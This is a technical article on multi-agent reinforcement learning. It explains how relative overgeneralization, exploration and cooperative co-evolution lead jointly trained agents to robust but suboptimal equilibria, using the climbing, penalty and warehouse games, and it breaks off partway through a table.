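# Why agents trained together settle on joint policies that are robust but not optimal

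## Joint policies, self-play and what "optimal" means for a team

When several agents learn at the same time, they often settle on behaviour that works tolerably with many partners and miss behaviour that would bring a higher reward if every partner played its exact part. Suppose two warehouse robots are learning by trial and error. They get a large reward for lifting a heavy load together, and smaller rewards for light loads that either can carry alone. A robot that tries the heavy load while its partner is busy elsewhere drops it and receives a large penalty. Early in training neither robot is dependable, so most attempts at the heavy load end in a drop, and each robot learns to avoid it. The robots then keep getting better at carrying light loads and leave the heavy one where it is, although lifting it together would bring a higher reward.

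Researchers have long used a closely related task, called box pushing, as a test problem. In *Macro-Action-Based Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Hoffman and Amato (2020) put two simulated robots in a grid with one big box and two small ones. Getting the big box to the goal earns 100, and each small box earns 10. A robot that pushes the big box alone loses 5. The big box moves only when both robots face it from parallel cells and step forward together, which two robots moving at random will seldom do. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) has the same rewards and penalty, and *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) still uses the task. Such rewards make the poor outcome possible but not inevitable, and whether learners end up there depends on how they train and with whom.

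### Agents, policies and the team's best

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that bring more of it. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines an *agent* as an entity that receives information about its environment and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The designer states that goal as a reward function. An agent's *policy* assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent has observed so far. The *joint policy* $\pi = (\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n)$ is the list of all $n$ agents' policies.

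An agent's reward usually depends on what every agent does, so the expected return $U_i(\pi)$ of agent $i$ (its total reward, averaged over chance) is a property of the joint policy. Robot 1's policy, for example, has a different expected return with a partner that always helps lift than with one that never does.

In a *common-payoff game* every agent receives the same reward, so a single number $U(\pi)$ scores the whole team. The *globally optimal joint policy* is whichever joint policy makes that number largest. (There may be ties, which do no harm to the definition.)

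Suppose the team's reward is 10 for carrying the heavy load, 2 for each light load, and −8 for a drop. If one robot tries to lift the heavy load alone and drops it while the other carries a light load, the team gets 2 − 8 = −6. The table gives the team's reward for one round.

| | Robot 2 lifts heavy | Robot 2 carries light |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 lifts heavy** | 10 | −6 |
| **Robot 1 carries light** | −6 | 4 |

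The best joint policy is plainly for both to lift. But the game has another place to stop. A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In symbols, writing $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except $i$,

$$U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'.$$

If both robots lift, a robot that switches to a light load takes the team from 10 to −6, so lifting together is an equilibrium. If both carry light loads, a robot that switches to the heavy load takes the team from 4 to −6, so carrying light loads is an equilibrium as well. (There is also an equilibrium in which each robot lifts with probability 5/13. It averages about 0.15, worse than either of the others.)

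In a common-payoff game, the global optimum is always a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can raise a shared reward already at its maximum. But a Nash equilibrium may not be the global optimum. A learner that considers only changes to its own policy can reach the 4, find that every change lowers the reward, and stop. Both robots would have to change at once to get from 4 to 10.

A single learner controlling both robots wouldn't have this problem. It would treat "both lift" as one action, try it, and record a 10. Albrecht and colleagues point out that in common-payoff games, such a learner keeps any optimality guarantee of the single-agent algorithm it uses. But the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of robots. With six actions each, three robots have 216 joint actions and five have 7,776. Many robots also have to act on what they see locally, without a central controller.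 So designers usually have each agent learn its own actions, and it then matters a great deal who its partner is during learning.

### Who the partner is during training

*Independent learners* each run their own learning algorithm on their own observations, actions and rewards, and treat the other agents as part of the environment. Robot 2 is learning too, so from robot 1's side its environment seems to change, and the same lift that failed on Monday succeeds on Thursday. Albrecht and colleagues call this non-stationarity, and it removes the usual guarantees that a single-agent algorithm will converge. Independent learning is still popular because it is simple and often does about as well as more complex methods.

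In *self-play*, an agent's partners or opponents are current or past copies of itself. In the simplest version, one neural network controls both robots, each from its own point of view. Albrecht and colleagues note that this can be much faster than training separate policies, because every robot's experience goes into the same network, but that it requires symmetrical roles. Some of the literature also uses "self-play" for agents that run the same algorithm with separate policies, but the narrower sense is the useful one here. Training often mixes in older copies. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of agents for the strategy game StarCraft II, describes self-play as training against the current agent, its saved earlier versions, or both.

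It is tempting to think that copies must coordinate, since whatever one decides the other decides too. That isn't how it works when the policy is random. The copies share their probabilities, but each draws its own action. If the shared network lifts with probability $p$, the team's expected reward in the robots' game is

$$10p^2 - 12p(1-p) + 4(1-p)^2 = 26p^2 - 20p + 4,$$

and this rises with $p$ only once $p$ is above 5/13, or about 0.38. Two separate learners face exactly the same threshold: lifting beats carrying for robot 1 only if robot 2 lifts more than 5/13 of the time. Below it, small improvements lead a shared network towards the light loads just as they lead separate ones. Copies also have a weakness that separate learners share less often, which is that they can settle on conventions no other partner can follow.

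*Cooperative co-evolution* is an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a separate population of candidate policies for each role, say a hundred for the left robot and a hundred for the right, so no candidate has a single partner. To score a left-hand candidate, the algorithm pairs it with one or more right-hand candidates, and it scores right-hand candidates the same way. In both populations, high scorers survive and reproduce with small variations. If 30 of the 100 right-hand candidates lift and 70 carry, a left-hand candidate faces a partner that lifts 30 per cent of the time, even if every candidate is perfectly predictable. Deep reinforcement learning also has population methods, but they usually work differently. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as keeping a pool of policies from previous iterations and training the current policy against it.

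### Exploration turns the partner into a distribution

A learner can't find out what reward an action brings without taking it. *Exploration* means sometimes taking actions other than the one that currently looks best. A common method is to pick a random action with probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise, and to shrink ε as training goes on. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly, explore by sampling from the policy itself. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that such policies start out almost uniform, and that designers often add a bonus for randomness that keeps them that way for a while.

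Exploration is harmless enough for a lone learner, which can discount its own random moves. With two learners, each one's random moves land in the other's results. What robot 1 learns about an action is an average over everything its partner does:

$$Q_1(a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2)\, R(a_1, a_2).$$

Here $R$ is the team's reward, and the weights $\pi_2(a_2)$ are the *partner distribution*, the mix of partner behaviour that training averages over. This mix can come from exploration, changes in the partner's policy over time, older copies in self-play and variety within a population.

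Suppose each robot can choose between the shared heavy load and two light loads of its own. At the start all three choices are equally likely, so a partner lifts the heavy load one time in three. Lifting then averages about −0.67 for the team, and carrying a light load about +0.67. Each robot therefore shifts towards light loads, which makes lifting even worse on average for the other. This pull towards actions that do well on average over a partner's behaviour, and away from those that make up the best joint policy, is called *relative overgeneralization*. With only one light load each, a random partner would lift half the time, and lifting would average 2, against −1 for carrying the light load. The best joint policy is the same in both versions and earns the team 10, so the results differ only because the distribution of the partner's actions does.

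More exploration later on helps only a little. Suppose both robots have settled on light loads, but each still picks at random among three actions 5 per cent of the time. Each lifts in about one round in 60, and they lift together in about one round in 3,600. About 59 out of every 60 of each robot's lifts therefore end in a drop.

The penalty for failure matters as much as the odds. If a lone lift in the three-choice game earned nothing but carried no penalty, a random start would favour the heavy load (about 4.67 against 3.33), even though carrying light loads would still be an equilibrium. So a poor equilibrium can exist without learners settling on it. This is consistent with an experiment in the textbook by Albrecht and colleagues, in which two simulated robots forage on an 11-by-11 grid for two items, one of which they can collect only together. The description of the task mentions no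 penalty for a failed attempt. Independent learners found the optimal joint policy, in which one robot goes to the shared item and waits while the other collects the easy item on the way. They also learned faster than a central learner, which had 36 joint actions to explore in each state, while each independent learner had six. The comparison with the warehouse isn't exact, since the foragers can have both items and the warehouse robots must choose, but the result is a reason not to expect every cooperative task to go wrong.

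### Where "suboptimal" has a meaning

In a common-payoff game, "optimal" has an exact meaning because the agents share one payoff, so no one has to weigh one agent's interests against another's. The warehouse robots get 4 per round when they could get 10, a shortfall of 6.

When agents have different rewards, there may be no joint policy that is best for all of them, so a weaker standard is needed. A joint policy is *Pareto-dominated* if some other joint policy gives at least one agent more and no agent less. The relevant cases here are those where agents settle on one equilibrium although another would be better for everyone. The stag hunt is the standard example. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each, and two who both go for hares get 2 each. If they split up, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter 3. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and both hunters prefer the stag.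 Christianos and colleagues calculate that a hunter whose partner chooses at random averages 2 from the stag and 2.5 from the hare. Unlike in the warehouse, two options are enough to pull the hunter towards the safer choice, because a hare hunter's reward doesn't fall when its partner's hunt fails.

They call games like this *no-conflict games*, meaning that all agents have the same set of most-preferred outcomes. Common-payoff games are a special case. Of the 78 structurally distinct games with two agents and two actions, 21 are no-conflict games.

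The Prisoner's Dilemma is a different problem. Mutual cooperation would give each player −1, but it is not an equilibrium because each would gain by defecting from a cooperating partner. The only equilibrium gives each player −3. This conflict of interest would remain even if both players knew exactly what the other was going to do. The warehouse robots have no such conflict, since each would lift if it could count on its partner to lift.

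Two-player zero-sum games are the opposite extreme. Whatever one player gains the other loses, so no change can make both better off, and every joint policy is Pareto-optimal, even when both sides play badly. In a solution of such a game, each player guards against the worst the opponent could do. Albrecht and colleagues note that all solutions of this kind give a player the same value, so there are no better or worse equilibria to choose between. In rock-paper-scissors that value is zero, and each player secures it by choosing at random. This caution loses a player nothing against an opponent who plays equally well. In the stag hunt, the same caution leads both hunters to hunt hares, which guarantee at least 2 whatever the partner does, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 they would get by hunting the stag together.

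Self-play has had its most famous successes in these games, from backgammon in the 1990s to Go and chess. These successes are good evidence that an agent can find and repair its own weaknesses by playing against itself. They are little evidence that copies with a shared goal will find the best way to pursue it, because the players in these games are opponents. Team games come closer to testing this. *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a "player" in this literature means one side of a game, which may be a single agent, as in Go, or several, as in the video game Dota 2. The two sides in Dota 2 are opponents, but agents on the same side win or lose together, and they can miss a better joint policy just as the robots do.

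## Relative overgeneralization: how averaging over partners favours the safer action

Relative overgeneralization, the effect that turns the warehouse robots away from the heavy load, got its name from Wiegand's 2004 work on cooperative co-evolution. In *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Wei and Luke (2016) define it as learners favouring the worse of two equilibria because each agent's action in that equilibrium is the better choice against arbitrary actions by the others.

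To put this in symbols, let $a^*$ be an agent's part in the globally optimal joint policy, $a'$ some other action, and $\mu(b)$ the probability that the partner plays $b$. The pull away from $a^*$ exists when

$$\sum_b \mu(b)\,R(a^*, b) \;<\; \sum_b \mu(b)\,R(a', b).$$

Wei and Luke give every partner action the same weight, which is about right for the start of training. The general form is more useful later, because the weights change as the partner learns. It also makes clear that the comparison depends on what partners do, whereas risk dominance, a criterion from game theory, compares two equilibria by how much players lose by deviating from each.

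The definition of relative overgeneralization doesn't require a penalty. In Wei and Luke's example, two agents each choose *a*, *b* or *c*. They get 10 if both play *a* and nothing if only one does. Otherwise they get 5 for two *b*'s, 6 for a *b* and a *c*, and 7 for two *c*'s. Against a partner that chooses uniformly at random, *a* averages 3.33, *b* 3.67 and *c* 4.33, so the agents settle on *c* and get 7. The pull towards *c* is slight, since *a* would be the best choice against a partner that played *a* 40 per cent of the time and split the rest evenly between *b* and *c*.

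Wei and Luke add that the effect needs at least three actions per agent. Simple algebra supports this when the reward is shared and partners choose actions uniformly. Suppose there are only two actions, a and b, and (a, a) is best. If b has the higher average reward for agent 1, then $R(b,a) + R(b,b) > R(a,a) + R(a,b)$. If b also has the higher average for agent 2, then $R(a,b) + R(b,b) > R(a,a) + R(b,a)$. Adding the two gives $R(b,b) > R(a,a)$, which contradicts the assumption, so averaging can't favour b for both agents. The effect can occur with two actions when the partner isn't uniform, as with a warehouse partner that lifts less than 5 times in 13, or when agents have separate payoffs, as in the stag hunt.

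### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) gives the standard worked example. Two agents choose simultaneously, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

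(The 1998 paper prints the table with the agents swapped. It is the same game, but the game isn't symmetrical, so the two agents' averages differ.)

The best joint action is (a, a), worth 11. Against a partner that chooses actions uniformly at random, agent 1's average payoffs are about −6.3 for a, −7.7 for b and 3.7 for c. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) calculate agent 2's averages as −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67 in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*. Both agents therefore start out favouring c.

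How reliable would the partner have to be for a to look better than c? Let agent 2 play a with probability $p$ and b with probability $q$. Agent 1 then expects $11p - 30q$ from a. From c it expects $6q + 5(1-p-q)$, or $5 - 5p + q$. So a beats c only if

$$16p > 5 + 31q.$$

With $q = 1/3$ the right-hand side is about 15.3, so $p$ would have to exceed 0.95, which is impossible because only 2/3 of the probability is left. No value of $p$ is high enough once the partner plays b more than 11 times in 47, or about 23 per cent of the time. If the partner never plays b, a is better than c as soon as $p$ passes 5/16, which is slightly below the 1/3 probability with which a uniform partner plays it. The partner's frequent use of b is therefore a bigger obstacle for agent 1 than its infrequent use of a.

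Now suppose both agents have settled on c and are getting 5. This isn't an equilibrium, because agent 2 can raise the reward to 6 by switching to b. Agent 1 can then raise it to 7 by switching to b as well. At (b, b), neither agent can improve the reward alone, and switching alone to a lowers it from 7 to −30. Both would have to switch to a in the same round to reach 11.

Agent 1 ends up on b, even though b had the worst average of its three actions. Averaging affects the final outcome indirectly, by eliminating action a early. The agents then improve one step at a time among the remaining actions.

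The final outcome, (b, b), also isn't robust in the ordinary sense, because a mismatch there can bring a penalty of 30, just as it can at (a, a). The robust action is c, and the agents leave it only when their partner has become predictable. Suppose each agent picks a random action some fixed share of the time and its preferred action otherwise. Agent 2 then moves from c to b only if agent 1's share of random moves is below 12 per cent, and agent 1 follows only if agent 2's share is below about 8 per cent. Starting from (c, c), agents that keep exploring more than 12 per cent of the time therefore settle on the joint action worth 5, those between 8 and 12 per cent on the one worth 6, and those below 8 per cent on the one worth 7, but none settle on the one worth 11.

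### What learners do in the climbing and penalty games

Claus and Boutilier used a simple form of Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate $Q$ of each action's reward and moves it a little towards each new reward from that action. The agents used Boltzmann exploration, choosing each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$. At a high temperature $T$ all actions are almost equally likely, and as $T$ falls the agent concentrates on the one with the highest estimate. In the climbing game $T$ started at 10,000, so even estimates as far apart as 11 and −30 would change the odds between two actions by less than half a per cent.

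Their plots of the climbing game cover 2,500 rounds and show the path just described, in which the agents began with (c, c), agent 2 moved to b, agent 1 followed, and they stayed there. The paper doesn't report how often learners reached the optimal payoff of 11 instead, but two later studies do. Matignon and colleagues ran independent Q-learners 500 times with a tuned exploration schedule, and 16 per cent of the runs ended at the optimum. Wei and Luke, using their own tuned settings, got 1,661 out of 10,000, or about 17 per cent. The close match may be partly luck, but both rates are low for a game with nine outcomes.

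The other game in the 1998 paper, the penalty game, has two best outcomes. The agents get 10 if both play a or both play c, 2 if both play b, and a penalty $k$ if one plays a and the other c. All other combinations give 0. Against a uniform partner, a and c each average $(10+k)/3$ and b averages 2/3, so b has the highest average when $k$ is below −8. Claus and Boutilier varied $k$ between 0 and −100, averaging over 100 trials, and found that heavier penalties made learners less likely to reach 10. At −100, they thought it virtually certain that the agents would settle for 2.

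That last expectation was too strong. Matignon and colleagues found that, with a well-chosen schedule, 97 per cent of runs reached 10 even with $k$ at −100, and Wei and Luke's Q-learners solved their version of the game 9,997 times in 10,000. So the same kind of learner nearly always avoids settling on the safer action in this game but usually settles on it in the other.

Claus and Boutilier also argued that the probability of the agents playing a deterministic equilibrium tends to one if the learning rate shrinks at the right speed, every action keeps some chance of being played, and exploration fades to nothing. That equilibrium need not be the best one. In the climbing game, for example, the agents may settle on (b, b) instead of (a, a).

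### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting a poor outcome rests on four claims:

1. A learner values each action by its average reward over what its partners do.
2. Partners behave in varied ways early in training.
3. The actions that make up the best joint policy lose a lot when the partner doesn't match them.
4. A learner tries low-ranked actions less often, so early rankings tend to last.

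If all four claims hold, and the losses from mismatches are large enough to reverse the ranking, learners will abandon their parts of the best joint policy before they have had much chance to play them together. But each claim has exceptions, and some matter a good deal in practice.

### Seeing what the partner did

An obvious way to avoid the averaging is to let agents observe each other's actions. A *joint-action learner* keeps a separate estimate for each combination of actions, nine in the climbing game, so it can learn that (a, a) gives a reward of 11 and that the −30 came from a mismatch.

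Claus and Boutilier compared joint-action learners with independent learners in a game that pays 10 for matching and 0 otherwise. Over 100 trials, the joint-action learners did only somewhat better, because each agent still had to choose its own action. It weighted its value estimates for joint actions by its beliefs about what the partner would do, which gave more or less the same average that an independent learner learns directly. The declining success rates in the penalty game also came from joint-action learners. These agents had enough information to tell that a better equilibrium existed, but they avoided it because they expected their partner to do the same.

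Using the extra information differently does help. In the penalty game with $k = -10$, Claus and Boutilier scored each action by its best possible joint reward, weighted by the probability that the partner would match it. The agents then reached 10 every time. Without the weighting, they did poorly because a and c both scored 10 and the agents failed to coordinate on one. Claus and Boutilier called these experiments preliminary. In *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, Fulda and Ventura (2007) had agents act randomly until their joint estimates settled, and only then shift towards the actions with the highest known reward. Those agents consistently found an optimal outcome.

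So averaging is a design choice, but letting an agent observe its partner's actions isn't enough to replace it. Matignon and colleagues also point out that such observation is often unrealistic in robotics, with many agents and imperfect sensors.

### Letting exploration fade

If designers reduce exploration over time, the partner becomes predictable, and its random moves should stop lowering an action's estimated value. This works surprisingly well in the penalty game, provided the timing is right.

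Matignon and colleagues tested several schedules with $k$ at −100, using 1,000 runs of 3,000 rounds for each. The temperature started at 5,000 and was multiplied by a fixed factor every round. With a factor of 0.9, it dropped below 1 within about 80 rounds, and no run reached the optimum. With a factor of 0.99, 62 per cent of runs reached it, rising to 84 per cent at 0.995 and 97 per cent at 0.997. At 0.998 the rate fell to 73 per cent, probably because the temperature was still about 12 when training ended. The best factors lie in a narrow range, and the researchers found their settings largely by trial and error.

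Letting exploration fade helps in the penalty game but not in the climbing game, probably because a different partner action makes a do badly in each. In the penalty game, a does badly when agent 2 plays c, but agent 2 also learns to avoid c because it incurs the penalty too. Suppose agent 2 has cut c to 1 per cent and plays a 30 per cent of the time. Agent 1 now averages 2.0 from a and about 1.4 from b, so a is the better choice even with a penalty of 100. Chance therefore only has to tip the agents slightly towards one of the two good outcomes. In the climbing game, a does badly when the partner plays b, and the partner shifts to b as exploration fades, which makes a look worse over time.

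Exploring for too long can also make agents abandon a correct ranking. Wei and Luke show a run in a noisy version of the climbing game in which both agents ranked a highest after about 2,000 steps, then switched to (c, c) about 500 steps later. They attribute the switch to stray exploratory moves. With their learning rate of 0.1, a single −30 lowers an estimate of 11 to 6.9, so a few unlucky payoffs close together can reverse the ranking. They got better results by having the agents stop exploring once the temperature fell below a set value.

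### How much a mismatch costs

The claim about losses is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can change the penalty and leave everything else alone. Matignon and colleagues did this in a game with several steps. The first agent can take a safe route worth 7, or lead both agents to a point where picking the same action gives the best outcome and failing to match carries a penalty of $k$. With no penalty, independent Q-learners found the best outcome in all 200 trials. With a penalty of 100, they found it in 6 per cent of trials and took the safe route in the rest. Both agents explored 5 per cent of the time throughout, without the benefit of a schedule that reduces exploration over time.

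The same caution appears in a pursuit task from that survey. Two predators chase one prey on a 10-by-10 grid and receive a reward of 10 for a capture, which requires one of them to move in while the other stands by in support. Moving in without support and colliding each carry a penalty of 50. Plain Q-learners made the fewest captures of the four algorithms tested, but they also incurred the fewest penalties, 2,325 over the last 1,000 test trials, compared with 3,333 to 6,109 for the others. The survey suggests that several causes combined, including policies that exploration kept disrupting, so the preference for safer actions explains only part of this result.

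How large the loss from a mismatch must be to cause relative overgeneralization depends on what the other actions earn. In Wei and Luke's example without penalties, action a earns nothing unless both agents choose it, but b and c still earn 6 when paired with each other. That difference is enough, even though no payoff is negative.

### Starting again

The climbing game is a partial counterexample to the claim that early rankings last. The agents initially rank c highest, then abandon it and settle on b, which looked poor at the start. Action a stays low in the ranking because each step makes the partner more likely to play b.

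Even the changes that do happen can be very slow. Claus and Boutilier note that beliefs built on long experience take a lot of contrary experience to overturn. A joint-action learner in the role of agent 1 prefers b to c only when it puts the chance of its partner playing b above 5/6. If it has seen its partner play c 500 times and weighs all its experience equally, it has to see b more than 2,500 times before it switches. They mention that in early trials, basing beliefs on a limited stretch of recent history helped considerably in practice.

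For a small game, a good solution is to train the agents several times and keep the best run. If each run in the climbing game has a 16 per cent chance of success and runs are independent, 14 runs give a better than 90 per cent chance of at least one success. The best run is easy to identify because the agents share a reward.

Restarting scales badly, though. If a task had ten separate choices like this one, and each came out right 16 per cent of the time, all ten would come out right in about one run in 90 million. Restarting also doesn't change the learning process, since each new run begins with two random partners and therefore the same averages of −6.3 and 3.7.

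### Telling it apart from other coordination failures

Learners can fail to coordinate for several other reasons, and the remedies differ. Fulda and Ventura proved that cooperative Q-learners behave optimally when three problems are absent: poor individual responses to the other agents, "action shadowing", and the need to choose between equally good solutions. Matignon and colleagues distinguish five problems. The table lists them and gives a case where each occurs without relative overgeneralization.

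| Problem | What goes wrong | A case without relative overgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| Equal optima (Pareto-selection) | Each agent picks a part of a different best outcome | Two actions, 10 for matching and 0 otherwise |
| Moving partners (non-stationarity) | Estimates go out of date as the partner learns | A partner that switches between two equally good conventions |
| Reward noise (stochasticity) | Lucky or unlucky draws distort the estimates | One agent alone, with an action that pays 14 or 0 |
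| Partner exploration (alter-exploration) | A partner's random move looks like a change of policy | Agents already at the optimum of the climbing game |
| Shadowed equilibrium | Deviating from a good equilibrium costs more than deviating from something else | The penalty game with $k = -5$ |

Failure to choose between equal optima, often called miscoordination, involves no bias towards safety. In the matching game, both actions average 5 against a partner that chooses uniformly at random, so the agents only need something to break the tie. Claus and Boutilier's learners broke it quickly, ending at each of the two solutions in about half of the trials.

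Relative overgeneralization can occur even when the partner's policy never changes. If agent 2 in the climbing game always played uniformly at random, agent 1 would face a stable environment and c would be its best choice. Agent 1's estimates would be accurate, but c is not part of the team's best joint action. When the partner learns, the changes in its policy help, raising the pair's payoff from 5 to 7.

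The usual remedy for reward noise conflicts with the remedy for the pull towards safer actions. Averaging over many samples removes noise, but the average also includes low rewards caused by a partner's mistakes. Optimistic learners avoid the pull by discounting low rewards, but they may then mistake lucky draws for good actions. Noise can also make learners fail where they would otherwise succeed. Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to larger teams and found that plain Q-learners with tuned schedules always reached the optimum with two to five agents when rewards were fixed. When the reward for the second-best outcome became random, the success rate fell to 6 per cent with four agents and 10 per cent with five.

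Partner exploration also becomes a bigger problem as the number of agents grows. If each agent explores 5 per cent of the time, at least one agent explores in about 10 per cent of rounds when there are two agents, and in about 40 per cent when there are ten.

The concept closest to relative overgeneralization is shadowing, a term used in two senses. For Fulda and Ventura, an action shadows a joint outcome when it is the agent's best individual choice but makes that outcome, and any other as good, impossible. In the climbing game, agent 1 can get at most 6 by playing c, so when c looks best, it shadows the joint outcome worth 11. This definition describes the agent's situation but not its cause. Wei and Luke treat relative overgeneralization as a specific and troublesome subcase of shadowing.

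Matignon and colleagues call an equilibrium a *shadowed equilibrium* if there is another joint policy for which the worst result of one agent deviating alone is better than the worst result of one agent deviating alone from the equilibrium. In the climbing game, a lone deviation from (a, a) or (b, b) can bring −30, while the worst lone deviation from (c, c) brings 0. So (c, c) shadows both equilibria, although it is not an equilibrium itself.

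Worst cases and averages often agree, but not always. In the warehouse game with two light loads per robot, lifting is worse on average against a uniform partner, but neither equilibrium is shadowed, because a lone deviation from either brings −6 at worst. In the penalty game with $k = -5$, (b, b) shadows the two best outcomes, because deviating from them can bring −5 and deviating from (b, b) never brings less than 0. But action a averages 1.67 against a uniform partner and action b only 0.67, so the averages favour the better outcomes from the start.

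## What cooperative co-evolution optimizes

The learners in the climbing and penalty games each had one partner, whose behaviour varied over time. In cooperative co-evolution, each candidate faces a population of possible partners, so its partners vary from the first round. Engineers have used the method since the 1990s to split large problems into parts, with a separate population searching for a good version of each part. For example, in a search for the highest point of a function $f(x, y)$, one population holds values of $x$, the other holds values of $y$, and a pair's score is $f(x, y)$.

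In his dissertation, *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2003, though some later papers date it to 2004), Wiegand concluded that cooperative co-evolution can't in general be relied on to find the best combination, because the populations tend to settle on parts that do well with many partners.

### How the algorithm works

The algorithm first fills each population with random candidates and scores them. The populations then take turns breeding. In each turn, the algorithm makes offspring from high-scoring parents, scores them with partners (*collaborators*) from the other populations, and decides which candidates survive.

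In a parallel version, all populations update at once, using collaborators from the previous round. In both versions, candidates breed only within their own population.

A candidate paired with several collaborators receives a reward from each pairing. The designer has to combine these rewards into one score, usually by taking the maximum, the mean or the minimum. Suppose a candidate for the left-hand warehouse robot is paired with three right-hand candidates, one that lifts the heavy load and two that carry light ones.

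| Scoring rule | Candidate that lifts | Candidate that carries |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 10 | 4 |
| Mean | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| Minimum | −6 | −6 |

The maximum puts lifting first, the mean puts carrying first, and the minimum gives a tie.

Wiegand compared these rules on a 64-bit string, with half the bits in each of two populations. The string consisted of small pieces, and the value of each bit depended on the other bits in its piece. The choice of rule made no significant difference when each piece lay inside one population, but the maximum did significantly better than the other two when each piece spanned both. With four collaborators, for example, the best results after 100,000 evaluations averaged 596 for the maximum, 507 for the mean and 398 for the minimum.

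The effect of adding collaborators also depended on whether the pieces were split. In a related test, using three random collaborators instead of one lowered the average result from 1,708 to 1,023 when the pieces were whole, because each candidate used three evaluations. When the pieces were split, the extra collaborators raised the average from 783 to about 810.

### The model

Wiegand modelled how the algorithm behaves without randomness, using equations from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through populations. The model has two infinitely large populations, each with a finite number of kinds of candidate. Kind $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of the first population, and kind $j$ makes up a share $y_j$ of the second. When a candidate of kind $i$ meets one of kind $j$, both receive the payoff $a_{ij}$.

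Every candidate meets every member of the other population, an assumption called *complete mixing*, and its score is the mean of the payoffs:

$$u_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, y_j, \qquad w_j = \sum_i a_{ij}\, x_i.$$

This is the same average over partners that an independent learner forms, with the make-up of the other population as the partner distribution. The shares then change according to the *replicator dynamics*:

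$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{u_i}{\bar u}, \qquad y_j' = y_j\,\frac{w_j}{\bar u}, \qquad \text{where } \bar u = \sum_{i,j} x_i\, a_{ij}\, y_j.$$

A kind's share grows if it scores above the average $\bar u$ and shrinks if it scores below. The basic model has no mutation, so a kind that dies out never comes back.

The equations require positive payoffs, so we add 7 to every reward in the warehouse game before applying them. This changes the speed of selection but not which action does better.

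| | Second population lifts | Second population carries |
|---|---|---|
| **First population lifts** | 17 | 1 |
| **First population carries** | 1 | 11 |

Suppose 30 per cent of each population lifts. Lifting then scores $17 \times 0.3 + 1 \times 0.7 = 5.8$, and carrying scores $1 \times 0.3 + 11 \times 0.7 = 8.0$. The average is $0.3 \times 5.8 + 0.7 \times 8.0 = 7.34$, so the new share of lifters is

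$$0.3 \times \frac{5.8}{7.34} \approx 0.237.$$

The same happens in the second population. With fewer lifters, lifting scores worse in the next round, and the share of lifters falls to 14.7 per cent, then 5.7, then 1.1.

If both populations had started with 45 per cent lifters, which is above the threshold of 5/13, lifting would have scored 8.2 against 6.5 and spread. A high share of lifters in one population can also make up for a low share in the other. If 60 per cent of the first population and 30 per cent of the second lift, the shares after one round are about 52 and 48 per cent. Both are above the threshold, so lifting takes over.

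### Why a stable optimum can be hard to reach

Wiegand proved that if one payoff is higher than all the others, two populations made up entirely of the parts that earn it are in a stable state, meaning that they return to it after a small disturbance.

The proof shows that a small share of deviants dies out. If almost everyone lifts, a carrier in the first population gets a payoff of 1 while the average is close to 17, so the carriers' share shrinks to about 1/17 of its size each round. More generally, if $a_{11}$ is the highest payoff, each round multiplies a small share of kind $i$ in the first population by $a_{i1}/a_{11}$ and a small share of kind $j$ in the second by $a_{1j}/a_{11}$. All these ratios are below 1, so the deviants' shares shrink toward zero.

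But the proof uses only the payoffs in the same row and column as the best one, so any payoff that is the highest in its own row and column also gives a stable state. For example, when both populations carry light loads, a small share of lifters shrinks to about 1/11 of its size each round, so that state is stable. A game with $n$ kinds in each population can have up to $n$ such states.

Stability describes what happens near a state. How likely the populations are to get near it depends on its *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which the process ends there. In the two-action warehouse game, if both populations start with the same share of lifters, they end up lifting together only if that share is above 5/13, or about 38 per cent. A start at 30 per cent is therefore outside the basin.

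An ordinary evolutionary algorithm avoids this problem in the same idealized setting, because each candidate specifies what both robots do, as a central learner would. With the same 30 per cent starting share of lifters, 9 per cent of candidates would have both robots lift and 49 per cent would have both carry. The lifting pairs would grow by a factor of 17/11 relative to the carrying pairs each round and overtake them in the fourth. By then, co-evolution has reduced the lifters to about 1 per cent, because it breaks up every successful pair after scoring it, and each half is next scored with other partners.

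### A tall narrow peak and a low broad one

Wiegand built a function to show how the width of a peak affects the outcome. Both $x$ and $y$ run from 1 to 8, and the payoff is the higher of two quadratic peaks:

$$f(x,y) = \max\left\{100 - s\left[(x-8)^2 + (y-1)^2\right],\; 75 - \left[(x-1)^2 + (y-8)^2\right]\right\}.$$

The better peak is at (8, 1) and has a height of 100. The other is at (1, 8) and has a height of 75. Raising $s$ makes the better peak narrower without changing its height.

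The table shows how much of the 8-by-8 grid the better peak covers at each width. The last column gives the average payoff of $x = 8$, the first population's part in the best combination, against a partner that chooses $y$ uniformly at random. The first population's part in the lower peak, $x = 1$, averages 57.5 at every width.

| $s$ | Share of grid on the better peak | Average payoff of $x = 8$ |
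|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.75% | 68.0 |
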